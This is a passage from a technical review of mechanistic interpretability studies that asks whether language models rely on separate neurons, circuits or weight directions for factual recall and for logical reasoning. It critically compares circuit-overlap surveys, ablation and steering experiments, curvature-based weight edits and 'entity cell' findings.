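If ablating the addition circuit cost addition 80 points and ablating the other five circuits cost it 50 points on average, the gap would be 30. A gap of zero would mean that addition suffers equally whichever task's circuit is missing. They did all this with both integrated gradients and relevance patching:

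| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Component circuits were stable from prompt to prompt but depended very little on the task. Neuron circuits were specific to the task, but few neurons recurred across its prompts. Li and Subramani got these results by setting units to zero. When they used average values instead, the gap was slightly larger for neurons and still small for components.

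Much of the overlap between component circuits arises because there are few units to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and a typical circuit contains about 22 of them. Any two circuits of that size must share at least 18 blocks, whatever the tasks are. In Gemma 2, the component circuits for Boolean logic and for the sentences about Mary and John were identical. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and the three heads mentioned earlier.

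Neurons can be specific to a task even when few of the top neurons recur across prompts. In Llama-3.2-3B, the top 10% for one prompt is about 23,000 neurons, most of which differ from one prompt to the next. The ARC Challenge circuit has only about 200 neurons, so it can make up at most 1% of those 23,000. Such a small circuit can still have a large effect. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neuron circuit removed all of the model's accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of it on the two ARC tasks and the colour task.

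But ablating another task's neurons lowered accuracy on those same four tasks by 26% to 31%, so the neuron circuits were far from independent. That drop is much larger than the 2.5 points that Han and colleagues found across domains. The gap also shrank with larger circuits, from 29.4 points with the top 10% of neurons per prompt to 18.1 points with the top 30%. Both surveys found the clearest separation in their shorter lists of neurons.

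Neurons may be the wrong units, so Li and Subramani tested whether finer ones would be both specific and stable. In Gemma 2 2B, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that re-expresses the residual stream as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Average reuse was 17.3% for features, compared with 9.4% for neurons, mostly because of the addition task, and specificity was about the same. Circuits made of whole components had over 90% reuse on every task in that model.

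### Science questions and Boolean logic

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the closest comparison of facts with logic is between ARC and Boolean Logic. ARC's science questions require facts that aren't in the prompt, whereas a Boolean expression contains everything the model needs. In every model, the neuron circuits for these tasks had a Jaccard index of at most 0.19, the maximum for any pair of tasks except ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, which ranged from 0.35 to 0.56. Taken at face value, this supports the idea that facts and logic use mostly different neurons.

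The ARC prompts are a much worse test of factual recall than prompts that replace France with Italy. Each ARC pair contains the same question and the same options in a different order, so the correct letter changes but the relevant scientific fact does not. A neuron that supplies the fact may therefore score zero, while a neuron that helps the model choose "B" over "C" scores well.

On Boolean Logic, four of the five models answered only 57% to 72% of the expressions correctly, when guessing would get 50%. Ablating the Boolean circuit did little more damage to this task than ablating random units, so there is little evidence that the circuit matters for logic. The fifth model, Qwen3-4B, answered 88% correctly and would be the best of the five for this kind of comparison.

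Differences in circuit size also limit the Jaccard index. In Llama-3.2-3B, the Boolean circuit has about 2,700 neurons and the ARC Challenge circuit about 200, so the index would be only 0.07 even if the Boolean circuit contained every ARC Challenge neuron. An overlap coefficient would be more informative here.

The published circuit sizes allow a rough estimate of the sharing that the index doesn't show. On average, the ARC Challenge circuit shares 74 neurons with each of the other five circuits. Even if it shared all 200 with ARC Easy, it would still share an average of more than 40 with each of the remaining four. Random sets of the same sizes would share about three. The colour task may account for much of this overlap, since its circuit is the largest and its answers are also letters. The overlap with Boolean Logic alone could therefore be smaller.

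### A survey that includes capitals

Hanna and colleagues tested whether models separate the form of language from its use. They used five "formal" tasks, which test grammar, word forms and word categories, and five "functional" tasks, which test knowledge, reasoning and keeping track of a situation. Han and colleagues, by contrast, use "formal reasoning" to mean arithmetic, code and logic.

One functional task is factual recall in the strict sense. The model continues "France, whose capital," with "Paris", and the matched prompt replaces France with another country, such as Italy. Another task, Greater-Than, tests reasoning. The model reads that a war lasted from 1842 to 18-something and has to choose final two digits above 42. The matched prompt changes the starting year to 1801. Greater-Than is closer to logic than a science question is, because the key information is in the prompt. But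 the model also has to know the order of numbers already, so the answer doesn't depend on logical form alone.

Hanna and colleagues used five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and looked for the edges between components that matter for each task. They ranked edges by the absolute size of their estimated effect. Instead of fixing the number of edges, they took the smallest set that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. If m is the full model's score on the task, m₀ its score when every input is the alternative prompt, and m_C its score when only the circuit keeps its original values, the fraction preserved is

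(m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

This rule ensures that each circuit accounts for most of the behaviour, which a fixed top-k list doesn't.

Across all pairs of tasks, the median Jaccard index was 0.11. It was 0.15 for two formal tasks, 0.11 for two functional tasks and 0.11 for one of each. The functional tasks, which include capitals and Greater-Than, therefore typically shared no larger a proportion of edges with each other than with formal tasks. These models have no common circuit that covers knowledge and reasoning but not grammar.

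Almost all of the overlaps were significantly above chance. Circuit sizes again varied widely. On average, the circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.71% of a model's edges, and the circuit for a task about coloured objects contained 3.00%. The index for two circuits of those sizes could not exceed 0.24, and it would be about 0.006 for random circuits of the same sizes.

Hanna and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other tasks and did find a division. Circuits did better on other tasks of their own type, formal or functional, than on tasks of the other type. Rai and colleagues likewise found that shared edges poorly predicted whether one circuit could perform another's task. For recall and logic, it would be worth testing whether the circuit for recalling capitals can also solve syllogisms, even if an overlap figure already exists.

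### Why the surveys differ

The three surveys used quite different methods:

| | Han and colleagues | *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* | Hanna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 24 to 123 billion | 2.6 to 4 billion | 2 to 8 billion |
| Units | Neurons | Neurons; heads and MLP blocks | Edges between components |
| Selection | Top 0.1% by total score | Top 10% per prompt, kept if in at least half of prompts | Fewest that preserve 85% of performance |
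| Jaccard index for different tasks | 0.03 across domains | Neurons: at most 0.19, except for the two ARC tasks; components: 0.56 on average | Median 0.11 |

The size of the unit studied affects the results most. Li and Subramani used the same models, prompts and scoring methods for neurons and for components, and reached opposite conclusions about specificity.

The scoring method also affects the measured overlap. When Li and Subramani scored components for a single task by integrated gradients and by relevance patching, the two circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks, both scored by integrated gradients, had an index of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. For neurons, the two methods largely agreed about specificity, even though their lists overlapped little, as noted earlier.

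The surveys seem to conflict most over grammar. Han and colleagues found that language tasks overlapped about ten times as much with each other as with tasks in other domains. Hanna and colleagues found hardly any difference, even though the tasks are similar and Han and colleagues took two of theirs from the other survey. But three of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with a word such as "this" or "those", and near-duplicates like these raise the average overlap within a domain. Hanna and colleagues chose five tasks that differ more from one another.

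The conflict may also arise partly because the studies compared lists of different lengths. Hanna and colleagues needed up to a few per cent of a model's edges to preserve 85% of performance, and their formal tasks overlapped 1.4 times as much with each other as with functional tasks. Han and colleagues got the same ratio, averaged over all four domains, when they used the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%. Edges and neurons are different units, so the match could be a coincidence. But both results would make sense if the most influential units are specialised and the many weaker units needed for full performance are shared.

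Larger models might also be more specialised because, as Li and Subramani acknowledge, they may have enough capacity for circuits that are both stable and distinct. The smallest model in the 46-task survey is six times the size of Li and Subramani's largest, so the surveys can't rule this out. Within the 46-task survey, though, separation did not increase steadily with size. Overlap was 3.5 times as high within domains as across them in the 24-billion-parameter model, 5.9 times in one with 32 billion and 4.3 times in one with 123 billion.

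Finally, the surveys differ in how they combine results across prompts, and this difference would affect recall more than any task they ranked neurons for. Han and colleagues add up scores, which puts a neuron that stores a single fact at a disadvantage, but it can still make the list if its effect is strong enough. Li and Subramani's rule would exclude such a neuron however strong its effect, because it matters for far fewer than half of the prompts. To find the neurons for a single fact, a researcher would have to rank neurons for that fact alone, using several wordings of the same question.

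## Experiments that remove recall or reasoning selectively

The overlap between top causal neurons does not show whether a model can lose recall while keeping logic, or the reverse. An experiment that showed both would demonstrate a double dissociation. Several studies have tried something like this, but they altered different units and defined "recall" and "reasoning" differently.

### What a double dissociation rules out

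Damage that weakens recall and logic equally can easily produce half of a double dissociation. Suppose a model prefers the right answer by a logit difference of 1 on a typical recall question and 4 on a typical logic question. Damage that subtracts 2 from both leaves −1 and 2, so the model now fails at recall but still succeeds at logic. A researcher might conclude that the damage hit a recall circuit, when recall failed only because it started with a smaller logit difference.

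Fragility can't explain the opposite result, in which damage makes this model fail at logic while it still succeeds at recall. Recall is the more fragile task here, so damage that weakened both abilities equally would make recall fail first. The loss of logic without the loss of recall is therefore the more informative half of a double dissociation.

Even both halves together can mislead, partly because of guessing. If a model scores 54% on yes/no logic questions, where guessing scores 50%, completely destroying its ability to do logic would lower its score by only 4 points, so the damage would seem to have spared that ability.

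Experiments that push a model towards recall or reasoning, instead of removing either, have another problem. A single adjustment can suppress either ability, depending on its direction, but this doesn't show whether the two share neurons.

### A claimed double dissociation

Fartale and colleagues make the most direct claim of a double dissociation between recall and reasoning. In the abstract, they describe the selective accuracy drops of up to 15% (discussed earlier) as the "first causal evidence" that the two abilities rely on separable circuits.

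The rest of the paper is much more cautious. Its conclusion describes the ablation of attention heads as inconclusive and lists activation patching and ablation among the experiments that future studies should carry out. The reported effect is also small. If half of the 60 questions tested recall, a drop of 15 points would amount to four or five questions. Removing random units might cause as large a drop, but the abstract gives no figure for this.

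The paper also has inconsistencies. One version of the abstract mentions two model families instead of three, although the experiments used only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The abstract describes the prompts as linguistic puzzles, but the limitations section describes them as geographical facts and simple two-step questions. The abstract also calls the neuron results less robust than the others, yet in the body, the top 50 neurons remained selective for recall or reasoning in all five rounds of cross-validation.

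Most of the detailed results describe activity rather than the effects of damage. Of the model's 28 layers, 15 were consistently specialised for recall and three for reasoning. The three reasoning layers included layers 1 and 2, which doesn't fit the older idea that lower layers handle memory and higher layers handle reasoning. Of the 784 attention heads, 239 were specialised for recall, 219 for reasoning and 125 for a mixture. About 31% of the 530,432 neurons had clearly different activations on the two kinds of question.

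These differences may have little to do with recall or reasoning. A reasoning question has to include its premises, so it is usually longer than a recall question and worded differently. Neurons that respond to length or wording would show reliable differences in activation between the two kinds of question, and cross-validation would not reveal the cause because every subset has the same mismatch in length and wording.

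Wang and colleagues found that wording can strongly affect measurements of this kind. They also studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 24 benchmarks they had classified as mainly knowledge or mainly reasoning. At the last token of each question, they measured the share of near-zero numbers in each layer's output. Individual benchmarks differed considerably in the lowest four layers, but the knowledge and reasoning groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.19).

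They then added "Answer:" to the end of every prompt so that all the prompts finished with the same token. The differences between benchmarks shrank, and the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.37 with the old one. The two groups still didn't differ significantly (p = 0.21). Adjusting for prompt length, by contrast, left the ranking almost unchanged.

Wang and colleagues did find a contrast when they used a different measurement. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the correct multiple-choice option from the residual stream before the model began to answer. In three models, the probe became steadily more accurate through the middle and later layers on two sets of biomedical and science questions. On a logic benchmark and a maths benchmark, its accuracy in two of the models stayed close to the baseline of always choosing the most common answer, and in Qwen it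 was only moderately higher. The contrast remained when they swapped the prompt templates between the two groups of questions.

One explanation is that a model can often retrieve a fact before it writes anything, but has to work through a maths problem in writing. That would be a difference between recall and reasoning, but it would not show that they use different neurons. Wang and colleagues make no causal claim because they did not ablate or patch anything.

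### Choosing between a memorised and a correct answer

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained models that could answer the same question either from memory or by inference from the context, then tried to switch them between the two. In one task, a prompt assigns animals and colours to several people. For example, Rose is a crimson eagle, Vicky is also an eagle, and the model has to give Vicky's colour. The context implies "crimson", but if Vicky was usually red in training, the memorised answer is "red".

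The other task is adding four numbers. The model was trained to output a meaningless code instead of the sum whenever the third and fourth numbers were one of ten particular pairs, such as 91 and 497. The code is the memorised answer, and the sum is the correct one.

They trained GPT-2 models from scratch and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B. Then they looked for near-identical prompts to which a model gave different kinds of answer. Swapping the first two numbers in a sum, for example, changes neither the total nor the pair that triggers the code, but it sometimes changed which answer the model gave. They collected between 6,500 and 80,000 pairs of prompts for each model and task, and ranked units by how strongly their activations correlated with the kind of answer. To switch the answer, they shifted the activations of the top units towards the values typical of the other kind. These are the success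 rates:

| Model and task | Memorised to correct | Correct to memorised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, colours | 83.7% | 35.8% |
| GPT-2, sums | 70.3% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, colours | 65.9% | 50.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, sums | 92.3% | 66.7% |

The units still worked after a second round of fine-tuning with a different random seed, with success rates between 55% and 77%. They transferred less well between tasks. Units from the sums changed memorised colours to correct ones 65.9% of the time, but changed correct colours to memorised ones only 22.8% of the time. Units from the colours task succeeded on only 15.4% and 9.3% of the sums.

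Huang, Fu and colleagues used a single ranked list and shifted the same units one way or the other, so their intervention falls short of a double dissociation even though it worked in both directions. It resembles the balance knob, so it doesn't support their conclusion that memorisation and generalisation use distinct sets of neurons. The models also already tended to give both kinds of answer, since training stopped once both had appeared, and switching between two available answers is much easier than removing an ability.

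The random control is weak too. In 100% of cases, shifting random units produced neither answer, so it apparently disrupted the output instead of leaving it unchanged. Each random shift could be as large as the largest shift in the real intervention, which probably made the random version far more disruptive. Some of the test sets may also have been very small. The smallest sizes that fit the Llama results are 13 cases for 92.3% (12 successes) and 41 cases for 65.9% (27 successes).

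The study is less relevant to the hypothesis than its title suggests. Its "neurons" are coordinates of the vector that comes out of the MLP block and a normalisation step, not hidden units inside the block. The memorised answers are wrong colours and arbitrary codes rather than facts such as the capital of France.

### Lesions of language units

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied a method from neuroscience to 18 language models. Neuroscientists find the brain's language network by comparing activity while people read sentences with activity while they read strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues made the same comparison in the models, using 240 of each, and selected the units that responded more strongly to the sentences.

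A unit in this study is one coordinate of the residual stream after one layer. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 coordinates each, so it has 131,072 units. Ablating a unit is more drastic than ablating a neuron, because it also discards what earlier layers added to that coordinate.

They ablated between 0.125% and 1% of the units in ten of the models, and did the same with three random sets of equal size for comparison. Even at 0.125%, ablating language units lowered performance on three language benchmarks much more than ablating random units (average effect size 0.8 versus 0.1). With 1% of its units ablated, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" when those were language units, but still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when they were random.

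In a benchmark with several kinds of task, the damage was far greater for judgements of grammar and sentiment than for two tasks that involve drawing inferences. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the inference tasks may depend on other units. Another possibility is that the models were already doing poorly on these tasks, which would have left less room for their scores to fall.

The results for reasoning were mixed. The brain's "multiple demand" network responds more to hard tasks than to easy ones, whether the tasks are verbal, spatial or mathematical. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for equivalent units in the ten models. Ablating these units damaged reasoning significantly more than ablating random ones in only three models. For social reasoning, the number was four.

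This suggests that specialised reasoning units are harder to find than specialised language units, at least among units of this size. The other seven models may still have specialised reasoning units, because a comparison of hard and easy tasks would miss a unit that performs the same logical step in both.

The lesions also don't separate language from logic. A model that can only write "foolfool" can't give a readable answer to a question about blints, even if it can still reason. The researchers did not look for units specialised for factual recall.

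### Recitation and factual recall

Studies of memory in language models often combine recitation, the ability to reproduce a particular passage of training text word for word, with factual recall, the ability to produce a fact however the question is worded. A model might learn the capital of France from thousands of different sentences and be unable to recite any of them.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to suppress recitation by editing a model's weights. After the edit, the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 could still complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". But it could no longer complete the line from *Macbeth* that begins "Double, double toil and trouble", and repeated "toil and trouble" instead.

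The edit relies on the curvature of the loss. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Its curvature is high in a given direction if a small change to the weights in that direction makes the loss rise steeply, and low if the loss hardly changes.

For a single memorised passage, the curvature is high in some direction, because a small change to the weights in that direction is enough to spoil the exact wording. But different passages depend on different directions. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one text in 10,000 and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every text. Their average curvatures are 0.01 and 1. Directions used for individual passages therefore have a low average curvature over many texts, while directions that many texts share have a higher one.

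Merullo and colleagues use this difference to decide what to delete. For each weight matrix W they want to edit, they take these steps:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens. For each token, record the vector a that enters W and the gradient g of the loss at its output.
2. Average aaᵀ over the tokens to get a matrix A, and average ggᵀ to get a matrix G. A describes which input directions are most active, and G describes which output directions affect the loss most.
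3. Find the eigenvectors of each matrix, which are its independent main directions, and their eigenvalues, which measure how strong each direction is. Call the eigenvectors of G u₁, u₂ and so on, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Call those of A v₁, v₂ and so on, with eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂ and so on.
4. Rewrite W as a sum of components Cᵢⱼ·uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ. Each component turns a signal along one input direction into a signal along one output direction.
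5. Estimate the curvature of each component as λᵢμⱼ.
6. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and delete the rest.

For example, if the eigenvalues of G are 3 and 1 and those of A are 4 and 1, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which total 20. If the chosen share is 60%, only the first component remains.

They did use 60% for OLMo-2 7B. They edited layers 23 to 25 of the model's 32, and only the two matrices that feed input to the MLP block's neurons. They chose these settings by testing how well different edits suppressed recitation without harming the model's general performance. They therefore did not tune the edit to produce its effects on facts, arithmetic and logic.

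### What the weight edit removed

The table shows accuracy before and after the edit. In the recitation tests, the model had to reproduce 48 tokens exactly from each of 500 training data passages, and the last eight tokens of each of 512 historical quotations.

| Ability | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | Training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| Recitation | Historical quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% |
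| Facts from memory | TriviaQA | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Facts from memory | PopQA | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| Facts from memory | Relations | 74.9% | 64.4% |
| Facts in the prompt | TriviaQA with a Wikipedia page | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Arithmetic | GSM8K word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Arithmetic | Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% |
| Logic | Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Logic | Deduction with three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
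| Logic | Deduction with five objects | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| Logic | Deduction with seven objects | 32.8% | 30.4% |
| Logic | Formal fallacies | 54.0% | 52.0% |

The edited model lost 13.2 points on TriviaQA when it had to answer from memory but only 4.0 when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page. The edit therefore mostly harmed the model's recall of facts rather than its ability to answer trivia questions.

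The best evidence that logic survived comes from the three deduction tasks, in which the model works out the order of several objects from clues. Before the edit, its scores were well above the roughly 33%, 20% and 14% expected from guessing, so damage to its reasoning could have lowered them substantially. The result for formal fallacies is much weaker evidence, because the model was barely better than guessing at judging whether an argument is valid or invalid. The 4.8-point improvement on Boolean expressions may be chance. The scores are multiples of 0.4%, which implies 250 questions, so the gain is only 12 questions.

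Arithmetic declined along with factual recall. In one GSM8K problem, the model had to count the sheep in three cities. Both the original and edited models correctly worked out that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The original model added these to get 260, but the edited one got 220. Han and colleagues group arithmetic and logic together as formal reasoning, so a single score for that domain could have hidden the fact that the edited model planned the solution correctly but added wrongly.

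Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of arithmetic. The model may have memorised individual sums, or it may calculate with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Their method can't distinguish between them because both would appear as low-curvature directions.

The loss of facts was also uneven. Within the Relations dataset, accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points. Accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78% relative to the original score. The edit may therefore separate common knowledge from rare knowledge as much as it separates logic from facts. A method that ranks directions by their average effect on ordinary text will tend to keep rules of logic, which apply to a vast number of texts, and delete the name of a particular chief executive, which matters in very few.

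The experiment shows only half of a double dissociation, because no edit removed logic and spared recall. Deleting the high-curvature components would probably break both abilities, since those components contribute to most text. Facts and arithmetic may therefore just be more fragile than logic.

Another edit gives some evidence that facts are not always the first thing a damaged model loses. Merullo and colleagues compared their curvature edit with BalancedSubnet, which learns from examples of memorised text which individual weights to switch off. Both edits made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, by similar amounts. But BalancedSubnet lowered the TriviaQA score by only 1.4 points and the PopQA score by 2.8, while the curvature edit lowered them by 13.2 and 20.9. On Relations, however, the reported score fell from 74.855 to 0.268 after BalancedSubnet, which is a large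 drop whether 0.268 is a percentage or a fraction.

BalancedSubnet also lowered the score on formal fallacies by 8.8 points, while the curvature edit lowered it by 2.0. Even alongside the TriviaQA results, this difference almost certainly doesn't supply the missing half of the double dissociation. The score after BalancedSubnet was 45.2%, which is below chance, and the model often wrote "measure measure measure", so it may have lost the ability to answer in a readable form.

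Kean and Boix-Adsera provide better evidence for the missing half of a double dissociation. They removed directions from the residual stream, which broke simple syllogisms but largely spared factual knowledge. The two experiments don't form a proper double dissociation because they used different models and different kinds of unit. Still, a difference in how fragile the two abilities are can't easily explain why one experiment damaged factual recall and the other damaged logic.

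### A direction between memory and reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, also worked with the residual stream, but they mostly pushed models along a direction instead of removing it. They collected one set of questions that depend on reasoning and another that depend on memory. Then they averaged the residual stream at the last token of the question over each set, and subtracted:

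r = (average for reasoning questions) − (average for memory questions)

They steered a model by adding α·r to the residual stream at one layer. A positive α moves the model towards its typical state on reasoning questions, and a negative α towards its typical state on memory questions.

They asked GPT-4o to score each question in MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, from 0 for pure memory to 1 for pure reasoning, and counted anything above 0.5 as reasoning. They added GSM8K and a multilingual version of it to the reasoning set, and PopQA and questions from Chinese humanities exams to the memory set.

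Steering improved accuracy by 0.8 to 15.5 percentage points in 22 of the 24 combinations of four models and six datasets, and left it unchanged in the other two. But Hong and colleagues steered the models in the direction expected to help on each dataset, and tuned the steering strength on separate validation questions. We can't tell from these results whether helping one ability harms the other.

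In a second experiment, Hong and colleagues tried a range of positive and negative values of α on the same datasets. Positive values improved performance on GSM8K and on GSM-Symbolic, a set of 5,000 problems made by changing details such as the numbers in GSM8K questions. Negative values lowered performance on GSM-Symbolic and improved it on the memory questions from MMLU-Pro. They lowered performance less on GSM8K, and improved it slightly at α = −0.05. Hong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models had memorised some GSM8K problems.

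The crossover is good evidence that the direction affects the balance between two ways of answering, but it isn't evidence of two separate mechanisms, because the same direction produced both effects. The direction may simply represent what type of question the model has received. That would fit another result from the same paper, a correlation of 0.84 in Llama-3-8B between a question's position along the direction and the score GPT-4o gave it.

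They also steered Llama-3-8B on 184 questions that it had answered incorrectly and whose position along the direction disagreed with GPT-4o's score. Accuracy rose from 0% to 21%, but it could not have fallen because the model had answered all of these questions incorrectly. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so an intervention that made the model guess again at random might get about 10% right. Steering with the same strength along a random direction would be a better baseline than zero.

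The two studies seem to disagree about arithmetic. In Merullo and colleagues' experiment, performance on GSM8K and factual recall got worse together, whereas Hong and colleagues found that improving one made the other worse. Both studies included a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. Before any intervention, it scored 67.5% on GSM8K and 80.7% on PopQA in one study, but 11.5% and 19.2% in the other, so the testing conditions must have been very different.

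Both findings could still be right. Retrieving a rare fact and adding 20, 80 and 160 may both depend on narrow, precise components, which the curvature edit deletes. The model may also need to be in a different state to attempt each kind of question, and steering changes the state without deleting the components.

These studies therefore test different things under the name "reasoning." Hong and colleagues' reasoning questions rely heavily on calculation, and half of Huang, Fu and colleagues' experiments consist of sums. The main evidence on logic without arithmetic comes from Merullo and colleagues' deduction tasks and Kean and Boix-Adsera's syllogisms. Only Merullo and colleagues measured recitation separately from the recall of facts, and recitation was by far the easiest to remove.

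### Separate directions in shared neurons

An edit to the weights can remove facts and spare logic even if both use the same neurons. The earlier example of signals turned by 45 degrees showed that two neurons can share two signals that remain separable. Suppose the input contains a recall signal R and a logic signal L at right angles. One component of the weight matrix sends R to both neurons with a positive sign, and another sends L to neuron 1 with a positive sign and to neuron 2 with a negative sign.

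| | Input to neuron 1 | Input to neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any edit | R + L | R − L |
| Recall component deleted | L | −L |
| Logic component deleted | R | R |

Deleting one component or the other gives a perfect double dissociation, even though both neurons handle both signals.

Merullo and colleagues edit components of this kind. Each one can affect the input of every neuron in its block, so deleting thousands of components may change nearly all the neurons slightly without switching any off. We can't tell from the experiment whether the top neurons for TriviaQA are also among the top neurons for logical deduction.

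The same is true of the direction that Hong and colleagues found, since neurons in many layers can add to it. It is also true of the units that AlKhamissi and colleagues altered, and of those that Huang, Fu and colleagues altered. These units are coordinates of a layer's output, and every neuron in the block can contribute to them.

A researcher could test the neurons in OLMo-2 by ranking them for rare facts and for logical deduction, ablating each list, and repeating the tests in the table of results. Comparing TriviaQA scores with and without the Wikipedia page would again help to separate the loss of facts from a general loss of ability. If the two lists were nearly identical, the curvature edit would still work, so an engineer who wanted to delete facts without harming logic might do better to edit directions in the weights than to look for neurons that store only facts.

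## How concentrated or spread out a single fact is

A short list of top neurons describes recall well only if a few neurons account for most of the retrieval of a fact. Suppose two models each give "Paris" a logit 5 higher than "Rome", and the effects of their neurons add up. In the first model, 10 neurons contribute 0.4 each and another 1,000 contribute 0.001 each. In the second, 5,000 neurons contribute 0.001 each.

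| | Concentrated fact | Spread-out fact |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the top 100 neurons | 4.09 | 0.10 |
| Share of the total effect | 82% | 2% |
| Neurons shared by two top-100 lists for this fact | about 18 | about 2 |

The last row assumes that noise decides the order of neurons with equal effects. In the second model, finding no logic neurons in the top 100 for recall would be very weak evidence that the two tasks use separate neurons, because the other 98% of the preference for "Paris" comes from 4,900 neurons outside that top 100, and all of the top 100 logic neurons could be among them. This is an extreme case of the shared remainder described earlier.

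There is evidence for both arrangements, partly because researchers have studied different steps of recall.

### Neurons for people and places

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single neurons that respond to one person, place or thing. They call these entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to a person's grandmother. They tested 200 popular entities, including 82 places and 48 people, in seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each.

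For each entity, they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They expressed each activation as z, the number of standard deviations above or below that neuron's average on 399 generic prompts. The neuron's score for the entity was

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

where both quantities are calculated over the prompts about that entity. A neuron scores highly if it responds strongly and about equally to every prompt. The neuron with the highest score was the candidate entity cell.

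In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidates were in the first six of the 28 layers. Yona and colleagues point out that the architecture doesn't force this result. But their score may favour early layers. The words before the name change from prompt to prompt, and in the first few layers they have had little chance to influence the vector at the name. The activations of neurons there should therefore vary less across prompts, which raises those neurons' scores.

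A high score only shows that a neuron responds consistently to a name, so Yona and colleagues also tested whether the model's recall depends on that neuron. They multiplied the neuron's activation by factors ranging from 1 (no change) to −3 (reversed and tripled). When they applied −3 to the Obama neuron, the recall score for facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump hardly changed (0.996). Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test: altering them substantially harmed recall for their own entity without destabilising the model.

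The effect is selective, but multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 is much more drastic than switching it off. Suppose the Obama cell supplies 0.3 of a signal that identifies Obama, and other neurons supply 0.7. Setting the cell to zero leaves 0.7. Multiplying it by −3 changes its contribution to −0.9, so the total becomes −0.2. By this arithmetic, any cell that supplies more than a quarter of the signal can cancel all of it. The test therefore shows that the cell can strongly influence the model's use of the name, but the cell may normally supply only a minority of the signal.

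In a second experiment, Yona and colleagues activated a cell without giving the model the name. They asked questions such as "Who is the spouse of X?", set the vector at X to an average over many entities, and then activated the Obama cell there. They used only the 109 questions that the model could answer when the prompt included the name. An attempt succeeded if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. Activating the right cell succeeded on 63.3% of the questions. Activating another entity's cell succeeded on 1.8%, as did using the average vector alone.

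One neuron was usually as good as several. Of the 79 entities in this test, 41 passed with a single neuron and 42 with up to five. But that is barely over half, and the 79 came from the 131 entities whose neurons had already passed the first test. Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the normal difference from the average, and reported the best one, which they acknowledge could make the results too optimistic. A neuron that normally contributes little could have a large effect at such strengths.

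The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had nearly the same cells as the base model. Qwen3-8B also had candidates in early layers, but there was less causal evidence for them. In OLMo, Llama, Mistral and OpenLLaMA, the method often found candidates, but their causal effects were much less consistent. All 200 entities are well known, so a model might not have a dedicated neuron for an obscure chief executive.

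Yona and colleagues think the cells represent an entity's identity rather than a particular spelling of its name. The same cell usually ranked first for misspellings of "Barack Obama", for different ways of writing "FBI", and for "Paris" in several languages. But in their list, Madrid shares a cell with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end with the same word, which is where the researchers measured the activations, so some of these cells may respond to a word more than to an entity.

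The Obama cell affects answers about Obama's wife, birthplace and party, so it seems to identify whom the question is about, and other parts of the model have to supply the answer. Even a perfect entity cell, then, would not contain a fact. Yona and colleagues likewise describe the cells as access points to factual circuits that are themselves distributed.

### Neurons for relations

The question about Obama's wife also requires the model to use the marriage relation. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons tied to 12 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a person's mother, in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2.

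Researchers ranked neurons by how well their activity distinguished prompts about one relation from prompts about the others, and took the top 3,000 for each relation. They then set those neurons to zero and asked the model about 50 new facts with the same relation. Accuracy fell noticeably for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The new facts shared no entities with the prompts used for the ranking, so the neurons must have had some role in the relation itself.

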